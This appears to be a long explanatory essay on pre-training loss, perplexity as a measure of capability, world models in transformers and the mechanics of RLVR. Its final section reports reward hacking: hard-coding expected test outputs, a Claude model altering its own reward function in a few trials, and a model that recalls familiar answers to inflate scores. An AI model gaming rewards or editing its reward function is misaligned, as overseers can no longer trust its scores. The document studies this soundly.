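Wu and colleagues also varied the reward. They trained models of 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, increasing the reward for the actual token in some versions and reducing it in others. Increasing it makes a model concentrate its probability on fewer options. The versions ended pre-training with similarly low perplexity (the exponential of the loss). But after further training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, models with 4 and 10 billion parameters did better if they had started from the more concentrated predictions. Models that predict text about equally well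 can evidently differ in how much they gain from later training.

### From single tokens to longer passages

During pre-training, a model predicts each token from text that somebody wrote. When people use the model, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake might lead to worse ones. Cao and Vempala prove that, in one sense, a low loss on single tokens still guarantees a sensible paragraph.

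One test of a language model is a distinguisher, a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 if the grammar breaks down or if a line of algebra does not follow from the one before. The distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over starting points in real documents. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two would have trouble passing such a grammar test, even if every word seemed plausible after those two.

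The theorem concerns a procedure in which a developer picks a window k, a maximum size for the tests and a tolerance ε. She trains a network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then does the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, she keeps the smaller one. Otherwise, she tries larger sizes. With a probability of at least 90% she needs only two sizes, and no test within the limits has an advantage greater than ε against the network she keeps. For a window of 100 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token.

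The proof turns any successful test into a better model. Suppose a test has an advantage of α. One can build a new model by multiplying the probability of each continuation the test flags by e^(−α) and rescaling the rest. Cao and Vempala show that the new model's loss is lower by at least α²/4k. The new model needs only a slightly larger network, since it consists of the old model plus the test. So if slightly larger networks can't achieve a much lower loss, no such test exists, and the developer never has to know what the tests are.

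Cao and Vempala consider a corpus of correct mathematical derivations that a small network can check. A large enough model that minimises next-token loss on this corpus writes correct derivations up to k tokens long. The required model size grows only polynomially with k and the size of the tests, and does not depend on document length. Block's lookup machine could not meet this size bound, because a table of every possible passage would be far bigger.

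The guarantee is still about resemblance to the corpus. Suppose the corpus consists of multiplication problems like 17 × 24, and writers answer that one with 418 instead of 408 10% of the time. A very small test can output 1 whenever the answer to 17 × 24 is 418, which never happens with a model that always multiplies correctly. On that problem, the test distinguishes the model from the corpus with an advantage of 0.1, because the model makes too few mistakes.

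Because the score is an average, a model could fail completely on a kind of document that makes up one in a hundred and still pass with a tolerance of 0.01. The tests also start only from the sort of text that the corpus contains, whereas Shieber's examiner could ask the machine anything. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands a footbridge will probably ask about a bridge that nobody has built, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

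The result has technical limits too. Cao and Vempala prove it for recurrent neural networks, while most current language models are transformers. They also assume that training finds the lowest loss for each network size, which ordinary training may not do. The network stays fairly small, but their bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially with k.

The slow running time is probably unavoidable. A program can easily generate documents that give a large number followed by its prime factors, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to work out the factors from the number, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for very large numbers on an ordinary computer. Checking the factors only requires multiplying them. For text like this, predicting what comes next can be much harder than writing the document or recognising a correct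 one.

### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

Developers have years of measurements of how the loss changed as their models became more capable, but they rarely publish them. OpenAI's chief scientist did so in a November 2026 essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor or compressor on a very large amount of data. The essay proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan as a series of common limits that a laboratory would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

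OpenAI measured the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68.

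These numbers are more concrete as probabilities. The typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the next token of code was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the model that did new mathematics. A reader who saw only these percentages would be unlikely to guess how much the models differed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

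The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication like 17 × 24. A model that can predict only that the answer has three digits has an expected loss of about 6.8 nats on such tokens, compared with 0.325 for the best forecast. Learning to multiply would lower the overall loss by about 0.0006 nats.

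In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

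In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a fairly mundane explanation for the change. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and it may have fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had fallen more steadily before. That fits gw's explanation reasonably well, but the two companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

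The flat part of OpenAI's curve is a bigger problem for perplexity as a measure of intelligence than the steep part. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

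Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw large-scale reinforcement learning at the company greatly increase capabilities while leaving the loss almost unchanged.

The software computes the loss on fixed text, one token at a time, so the model cannot write out intermediate steps. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use many tokens of output. That skill would raise test scores without changing the loss much, which might explain why two indices of capability show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. If they are right, perplexity measures something like what a model can predict without writing out intermediate steps.

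The loss figures may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so an equally good model would appear to have a higher loss. This could explain some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4, but probably not most of it, because GPT-4o and o3 differ so much at the same loss.

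The score also depends on which text the model is asked to predict. Adding more code to a model's training data will make it better at predicting code, whether or not it improves at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models on public datasets from different years. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset was not a fair way to compare models trained on different data, so they used ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions instead.

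Raschka still finds it fascinating how well the loss tracks what people notice in practice. His explanation of the training stages suggests why this correlation exists and why it has exceptions. He says pre-training gives a model knowledge, and later training lets the model access it. A lower loss on unseen code is good evidence that a model has learned more of the regularities in code. Hills or de Regt would ask whether it can use those regularities to solve a problem, and GPT-4o and o3 differed greatly in that ability.

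### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks text prediction is the wrong kind of objective. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token is not really a goal because it changes nothing in the world. The next token in a document is the same whatever the model predicts. A model trained this way learns what a person would say in some situation, but it never acts and finds out what happens.

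Patel replied that pre-training could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience later. Sutton disagreed, arguing that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the starting point can't be knowledge of anything. As a claim about the loss, this goes a little too far, because the text does settle which token came next. But that token is only what the writer wrote, so if the writer put 418, the loss counts 418 as the right answer even if it is wrong.

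In a later essay, Patel argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The derivation by Wu and colleagues makes that precise, but it doesn't do much to answer Sutton's complaint that the model's actions make no difference to what follows. In these episodes, the next context comes from the document whichever token the model picks.

A better reply is that documents contain many records of actions and their results. A laboratory notebook gives the voltage and then the meter reading, and a computer log gives a command and then its output. To predict the reading, a model has to predict what happened, or at least what somebody wrote down. It may do this by representing the circuit or by some simpler method. But Sutton can still point out that these records cover only what people happened to try. If a model is uncertain about the effect of a higher voltage, it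 can't test one during pre-training.

In later training, a model's actions can have consequences, and some of them can be mistakes. In the tool-use stage of Amazon's recipe, for example, the reward depends on the state of a database after the model has finished working on it. When Patel brought up models that had won gold medals in mathematics, Sutton answered that mathematics is mainly computation, whereas an agent has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world. A database is closer to mathematics than to the physical world in that respect. But later training of this kind does mean that Sutton's objection is strongest against a base model, and how much of it applies to a finished model depends on what the later rewards measure.

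## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended nearly the opposite view to Sutton's. He thinks a model can't predict text very well without learning about whatever produced it. He explained why in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4 launched.

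*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript, includes Sutskever's best-known example, a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the culprit, and the next word to predict is the name. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting words like that one, it understands the text better. He called text "a projection of the world", and told Patel the same month that predicting a token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

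He also had some evidence. An early OpenAI network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, contained a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Models trained only on text could also identify red as more like orange than like blue.

Sutskever didn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

1. Hidden states produce the text. They include facts about the world and the thoughts of the people who write about it.
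2. The best possible prediction of the text uses those states.
3. Training brings a model close to the best possible prediction.
4. A model that uses the states represents them in a form that it can also use for other tasks.
5. So training a model to predict text gives it a representation of the world that it can use for other tasks.

Hills and de Regt look for abilities that extend to new cases, so on their accounts a model that fit the conclusion would understand a good deal.

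### From hidden states to forecasts

Text often depends more on the writer's mind than on the events it describes. The crime in a detective novel never happened, so the culprit is whoever the author chose. A reader who knows the genre might guess correctly by suspecting the helpful doctor with the perfect alibi, without following the clues, and a model that predicted culprits well might likewise have learned mainly about novelists.

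The premise that the best prediction uses the hidden states is partly a matter of mathematics. Suppose the next token y depends only on the current hidden state s. The model can't observe s, only the history h, which is the text so far. The best forecast is then

p(y | h) = Σ p(y | s) b(s), where b(s) = p(s | h).

Researchers call b a belief state. It is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that it is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the future. The belief state is therefore enough to calculate the best forecast, but a model can make that forecast without having the belief state, because different beliefs can lead to the same forecast.

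Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a simple game in which a counter moves along a row of up to five squares. The text records each move as left, right or stay, and every legal move is equally likely. On a row of five, the best forecast at either end gives each of the two legal moves a probability of one half. On any of the three middle squares, it gives each of the three moves a probability of one third, so the forecast doesn't depend on which middle square the counter is on.

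The exact square will matter later, since one more step to the left might bring the counter to the end. But a transformer can look back over the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction and work out again whether the counter has reached an end. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) argues generally that because a transformer can look back without restriction, it has no built-in pressure to compress its history into one summary.

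Training comes close to the best prediction in small artificial worlds like this one. With novels, the loss rewards working out the ending much less, because the culprit's name is such a small part of the text. In a book of 100,000 tokens, always getting the name right, instead of guessing evenly among six suspects, would lower the average loss by about 0.00002 nats. Following the plot would also help predict other words, so the incentive is larger than this, but a model could predict most of the book very well without being able to identify the culprit.

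### Othello and the board

The remaining premise, that the model can use the states for other tasks, is empirical. Much of the early evidence came from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. They found that a probe, a small separate network trained on the model's activations, could recover the contents of each square. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

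Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple probe was much better at identifying whether a disc on the board belonged to the player whose turn it was than whether the disc was black or white.

These experiments became the standard example of a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data. They are good evidence that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent things that never appear in its training text. But a probe can find information that the model uses only to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello model's calculations looked more like a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, than a single coherent model of the board.

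### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues wanted to test whether a model would use the hidden states when it learned something new. Their main example was the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the paths by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law applies to many problems besides orbits.

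They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens to predict the planets' positions. On systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what one would get by assuming the planets hadn't moved.

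Their test, the inductive bias probe, depends on the fact that a few examples never settle how to continue. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the examples equally well. If a model has learned to think of Othello games as boards, so to speak, it should generalise by board. To check this, Vafa and colleagues assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained the model a little further on 100 labelled games, and recorded what it predicted for other games. They did this with 100 different sets of labels and calculated two quantities:

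- Respecting states is the probability that two inputs with the same hidden state get the same prediction.
- Distinguishing states is one minus the probability that two inputs with different hidden states get the same prediction.

A model needs both, because one that answered 1 to every input would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. The table gives the results for two kinds of network on Othello, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last column gives their accuracy on a further task they learned, which was to say which colour has more discs on the board.

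| Network | Respecting states | Distinguishing states | Accuracy on the disc count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer, pre-trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba-2, no pre-training | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2, pre-trained on moves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues tested a pre-trained transformer whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But pre-training did not make the model any more likely to treat two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board position, and it made the model worse at telling different positions apart. The researchers conclude that such models have little inductive bias towards the state of the board.

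The results in the last column are more encouraging. Pre-training on moves made both networks much better at counting discs, which requires knowledge of the board. This is an example of transfer, which means success on tasks that differ from the training tasks but need the same knowledge. The networks had evidently learned something reusable, even if it wasn't a clean representation of the whole board.

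Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation in what the objective requires. When they trained a model further to draw the board, its drawings often had squares wrong but allowed exactly the right legal moves. The models were also more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. As with the counter on the middle squares, next-token prediction gives little immediate reward for telling such boards apart.

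The hidden state for the orbits consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that received these quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers fitted F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) to the predictions for one sample of solar systems, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) to those for another. It found a different formula for each of five samples, none close to Newton's law, but recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

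The strange formulas are better evidence that no simple law describes the model's predictions than that the network contains five laws of its own. If a model's predictions are bad, a formula-finding program will probably return a different odd expression for each sample.

A fairer complaint is that the orbits contained almost no information about the planets' masses. The planets in the simulation didn't pull on one another and the sun barely moved, so a heavy planet and a light one would follow almost the same path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two force readings from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It did no better, and its formula was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

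### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to how it received the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token started with a random list of numbers, so at first the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. The model had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

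The model's token representations only partly captured the true coordinate. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in them that matched it, and the best one explained 86% of the variation. In the resulting map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. Newton's law of gravity requires the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

In smaller experiments with a single oscillating coordinate, the map's error followed

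1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where R² is the share of variation the map explains, D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues added three biases to the training. The first was smoothness. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby points started out close together. With this change, small errors built up as the network continued from its own output, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. To prevent this, they added random noise to the positions the network was given during training, so it learned to predict from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best version that used bins.

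But a network with a context of 100 positions learned Kepler's account rather than Newton's. Probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9).

The bias that changed this was locality. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³,

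where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Everything on the right depends on just two positions. Liu and colleagues cut the context to two, which left the network unable to fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the path. Probes then recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

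The result is weaker than Newton's law in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept GM fixed at 1, so their network learned how the pull varies with distance but could not learn how it varies with mass. Their evidence also comes from probes, which Vafa and colleagues had avoided because a probe doesn't show how a model will use the information in a new task.

Choosing a context of two also relied on some hindsight, because that is the number Newton's laws require. Someone who didn't know the laws could have tried different lengths, but picking the one with the lowest loss would have led them to the longer context. It predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

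Whether the ellipse is worse depends on how it is used. If a rocket motor briefly pushed the planet, its earlier positions would lie on an ellipse it no longer followed, and a network that relied on them would make wrong predictions for a while. A network that computed the force from the last two positions would predict correctly again as soon as both came after the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a mechanistic model of this kind can generalise reliably to situations far outside its training data.

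### Several solutions to one objective

The two sets of experiments point to the same weakness in Sutskever's argument. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities a network produces, networks that work quite differently inside can score equally well. Unlike Wilkenfeld's measure of economy, the loss also does not penalize long hypotheses. Architecture, data and the details of training help determine which solution a network learns.

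If that is right, other models should also score well without a faithful internal model of the world, and some do. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find routes through street networks, which they did with about 97% accuracy. If a network represents where it is and where it can go, its activations should be similar for two positions that lead to the same place. After ordinary next-token training, the similarity between activations for positions that would meet two steps later was 0.055, no higher than for random pairs.

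Training the network to predict the next two tokens at once raised it to 0.264 but also encouraged shortcuts. In a tiny example with the routes A to C to E and B to D to E, the two-token version strengthened a link from A to D that never occurs in the data. Training it to predict further ahead therefore brought the network closer to a belief state in one respect, but also made it less faithful to the map.

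The same gap appears in systems that have an explicit internal simulator. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a simulator faithful if it preserves the full state of the environment and changes as the environment does. They tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which train their simulators partly by reward, on simple physical tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Both could earn high rewards even when their simulators diverged from the environment within a few steps.

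To find out how this was possible, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the simulator alone. For versions that worked from images, the reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because the removed parts had been making up for a bad simulator.

Other researchers have found signs that training data lead different networks to similar solutions. Huh and colleagues observed that image models and language models represent things more similarly as they get bigger, and suggested that both are converging on a shared representation of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It would be odd for networks trained on different kinds of data to develop similar representations if the training objective did not constrain what they learn internally.

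Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, measured how much image models and text models agree. They counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model matched those of its caption in a text model. The largest language model they tried, with 72 billion parameters, shared about 15% of its neighbours with the image model. A text model with 109 million parameters reached 18% after training on pairs of descriptions of the same scene. On the same collection of texts, this training needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement.

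They also prove, for an idealised version of their method, that separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. Two captions of a photograph describe the same scene in different words, whereas two halves of a document share the author's style as well as the subject. Networks trained to predict the next token do converge to some extent, and more so at larger scale, but which examples the training compares appears to matter a great deal.

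One remedy is to change the objective to reward a good summary of the past. A method called NextLat trains a network to predict both the next token and its own next hidden state, and *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) reports a proof that the hidden state then converges to a belief state. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) warns that, outside a narrow class of linear systems, low one-step error doesn't determine how the model's predictions unfold over many steps.

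### From small models to frontier models

Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit model only on coordinates. A frontier model's training text also includes physics textbooks, tables of forces and programs that simulate orbits. Learning one law that connects all of these helps a model predict them, and an ellipse doesn't connect them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite a formal argument by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to pursue a sufficiently general range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Varied training text might similarly narrow the possible solutions.

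On the other hand, frontier models have enough parameters to store many separate tricks, and their contexts are far longer than the hundred positions that led to ellipses. The small experiments alone cannot show which of these differences matters more.

Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values measured, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied here. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now much less capable than the best current models.

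More recent tests of language models have had mixed results. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called WebDreamer in which a language model predicts what would happen after each possible click on a web page before choosing one. WebDreamer did substantially better than systems that only reacted to the page. *WMLLM* (2026) summarises other studies as finding strong predictions over short horizons but limited consistency over long ones. Another survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that frontier models were near chance at working out the result of several physical actions in a row, which people do very accurately.

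*World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running as events happened in it. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking which events caused which. This weakness is discouraging if, as Grimm holds, understanding is mainly a grasp of causes.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), current models wrote programs to simulate games. Of the 134 programs that ran properly, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version, and most of the others had added something. There is often more than one reasonable way to describe a game, so a different structure is not necessarily a mistake. Underdetermination therefore affects the world models that language models write down as well as the ones inside them.

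The best evidence for Sutskever's argument may still be OpenAI's record of its models' prediction losses, in which the models that predicted code best also began to do new mathematics. Later reinforcement learning makes that record hard to interpret, and none of the tests of frontier models isolates what they learned from prediction alone. The evidence fits a modest version of his argument, in which better prediction tends to bring more knowledge of what produced the text but doesn't guarantee that a model will organise that knowledge so that it carries over to new problems.

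Sutskever's view has also changed somewhat. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Sutskever suspected that reinforcement learning was part of the problem, because companies choose what to train on, often inspired by the tests they want to do well on.

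## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards

Part of Sutskever's worry about reinforcement learning was who picks the problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer, which a model can get right by working it out, by remembering it, or by making two mistakes that cancel. The developers' choice of problems affects how often each method succeeds, and therefore which ones training strengthens.

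### From a reward to an update

The checking program can be simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mathematics grader that reads the expression the model put in a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary, and uses an algebra program to decide whether the result equals the reference answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek relied on rules like this for its large-scale reasoning training and avoided neural reward models there to prevent reward hacking.

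*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the objective as an expected reward. Let q be a question, o a complete response with its reasoning and answer, and R(o) the reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For one question, training tries to raise

J = Σ π(o | q) R(o),

which is simply the probability that the policy π gets the question right. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible responses. The policy gradient, applied here to whole responses instead of single tokens, gets around the problem in four steps:

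1. The reward for a given response doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of J is Σ R(o) ∇π(o | q).
2. Since ∇π = π ∇ ln π, this equals Σ π(o | q) R(o) ∇ ln π(o | q). That is an average over the policy's own responses, so software can estimate it by sampling a few.
3. Subtracting the same number b from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one. A value of b near the mean reward makes the estimate less noisy.
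4. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The update therefore multiplies the gradient for every token by the same number, R(o) − b, whether the token belonged to the key step or to a slip that happened not to matter.

DeepSeek introduced a popular way of choosing b in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to the same question and the checker scores each one. Response i then gets an advantage,

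A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

which takes the place of R(o) − b. If two responses out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two right responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58, so the update makes every token of the right responses more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If only one response is right, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare and the question contributes nothing.

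*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's book, notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages on questions where the rewards vary little. These can be the hardest questions, where only a few attempts succeed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes two ways GRPO also restrains updates. It limits the credit an update can get for changing a token's probability, and it penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model.

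### Deriving or recalling

Suppose a model has two ways of answering a mathematics question. With probability 0.3 it derives the answer, and with probability 0.7 it recalls one from its training text and writes some plausible steps around it. Two parameters called logits control the choice, and raising one of them makes that strategy more probable. For a policy like this, the gradient for each logit is

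π_i (r_i − J),

where π_i is the probability of the strategy, r_i is how often it gives the right answer, and J is the mean reward.

On familiar problems, derivation is right 70% of the time and recall 80%. If a model uses derivation on 30% of attempts and recall on the other 70%, its mean reward is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77. The update for derivation is 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.77) = −0.021, so training makes derivation less likely. On new problems, derivation is still right 70% of the time, but recall is right only 10% of the time.

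| Problems | Derivation right | Recall right | Mean reward | Update to derivation | Update to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | −0.021 | +0.021 |
| New | 70% | 10% | 0.28 | +0.126 | −0.126 |

Both rows use the same objective, checker and model. Training on familiar problems moves the model towards recall, while training on new problems moves it towards derivation six times as strongly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change the sizes of these updates but not their directions.

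If the training set mixes familiar and new problems, derivation gets more reward than recall once more than one problem in seven is new. This assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. A model that can tell which problems are familiar would get more reward by recalling the answers to those and deriving the rest. Its score on the familiar problems would then be little evidence of whether it can derive answers.

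Training updates a rare strategy weakly, as it does a correct answer that the policy seldom produces. If the model derived its answers only 1% of the time, the update towards derivation on new problems would be 0.006 instead of 0.126.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

The policy in this example never receives the reward as an input. The software uses the reward to scale an update, and the policy could learn to derive every answer without representing reward at all. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made a general argument of this kind about policy-gradient methods in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He was arguing against a common assumption that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning would pursue reward for its own sake.

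Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. A press would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if such a plan was already guiding the robot. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press the button itself, since pressing it doesn't put rubbish away.

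Training selects policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these need not be policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward. If the goal was the only red object in training, a policy that heads for red objects earns as much as one that heads for the goal. Similarly, a policy that remembers the answers to familiar problems can earn as much on them as one that understands the mathematics.

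The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two sides partly mean different things by "target". The training algorithm changes parameters to raise the reward, but the trained policy may aim for something else. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the measure of success that shapes an agent from the states the agent tries to bring about. It notes that the two can differ when training stops before the agent is used.

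In a later post, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that policies know nothing about reward early in training, so the first updates could not strengthen any thoughts about it. But a language model has already read a lot about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks models that seek reward for its own sake are more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Because this was one experiment on an older model, it is weak evidence of what current models would do.

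Turner separates this from most of what people call reward hacking, such as hard-coding the tests' expected outputs instead of writing the function the tests were meant to check. A policy can learn to do that without wanting reward, just as it can learn to recall answers.

### When right answers favour sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding right answers tends to improve the reasoning behind them. They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of the policy's chains that are correct. A correct chain leads to the right answer with probability α, and a flawed one with probability β.

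Their main assumption is that α is greater than β, so that sound reasoning is likelier than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. They think pre-training gives models strong enough logical habits for this to hold. They also assume that the group of responses is large and that its rewards are not all the same. The theorem then takes four steps:

1. The mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β.
2. The average advantage of a correct chain is (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.
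3. The average advantage of a flawed chain is (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.
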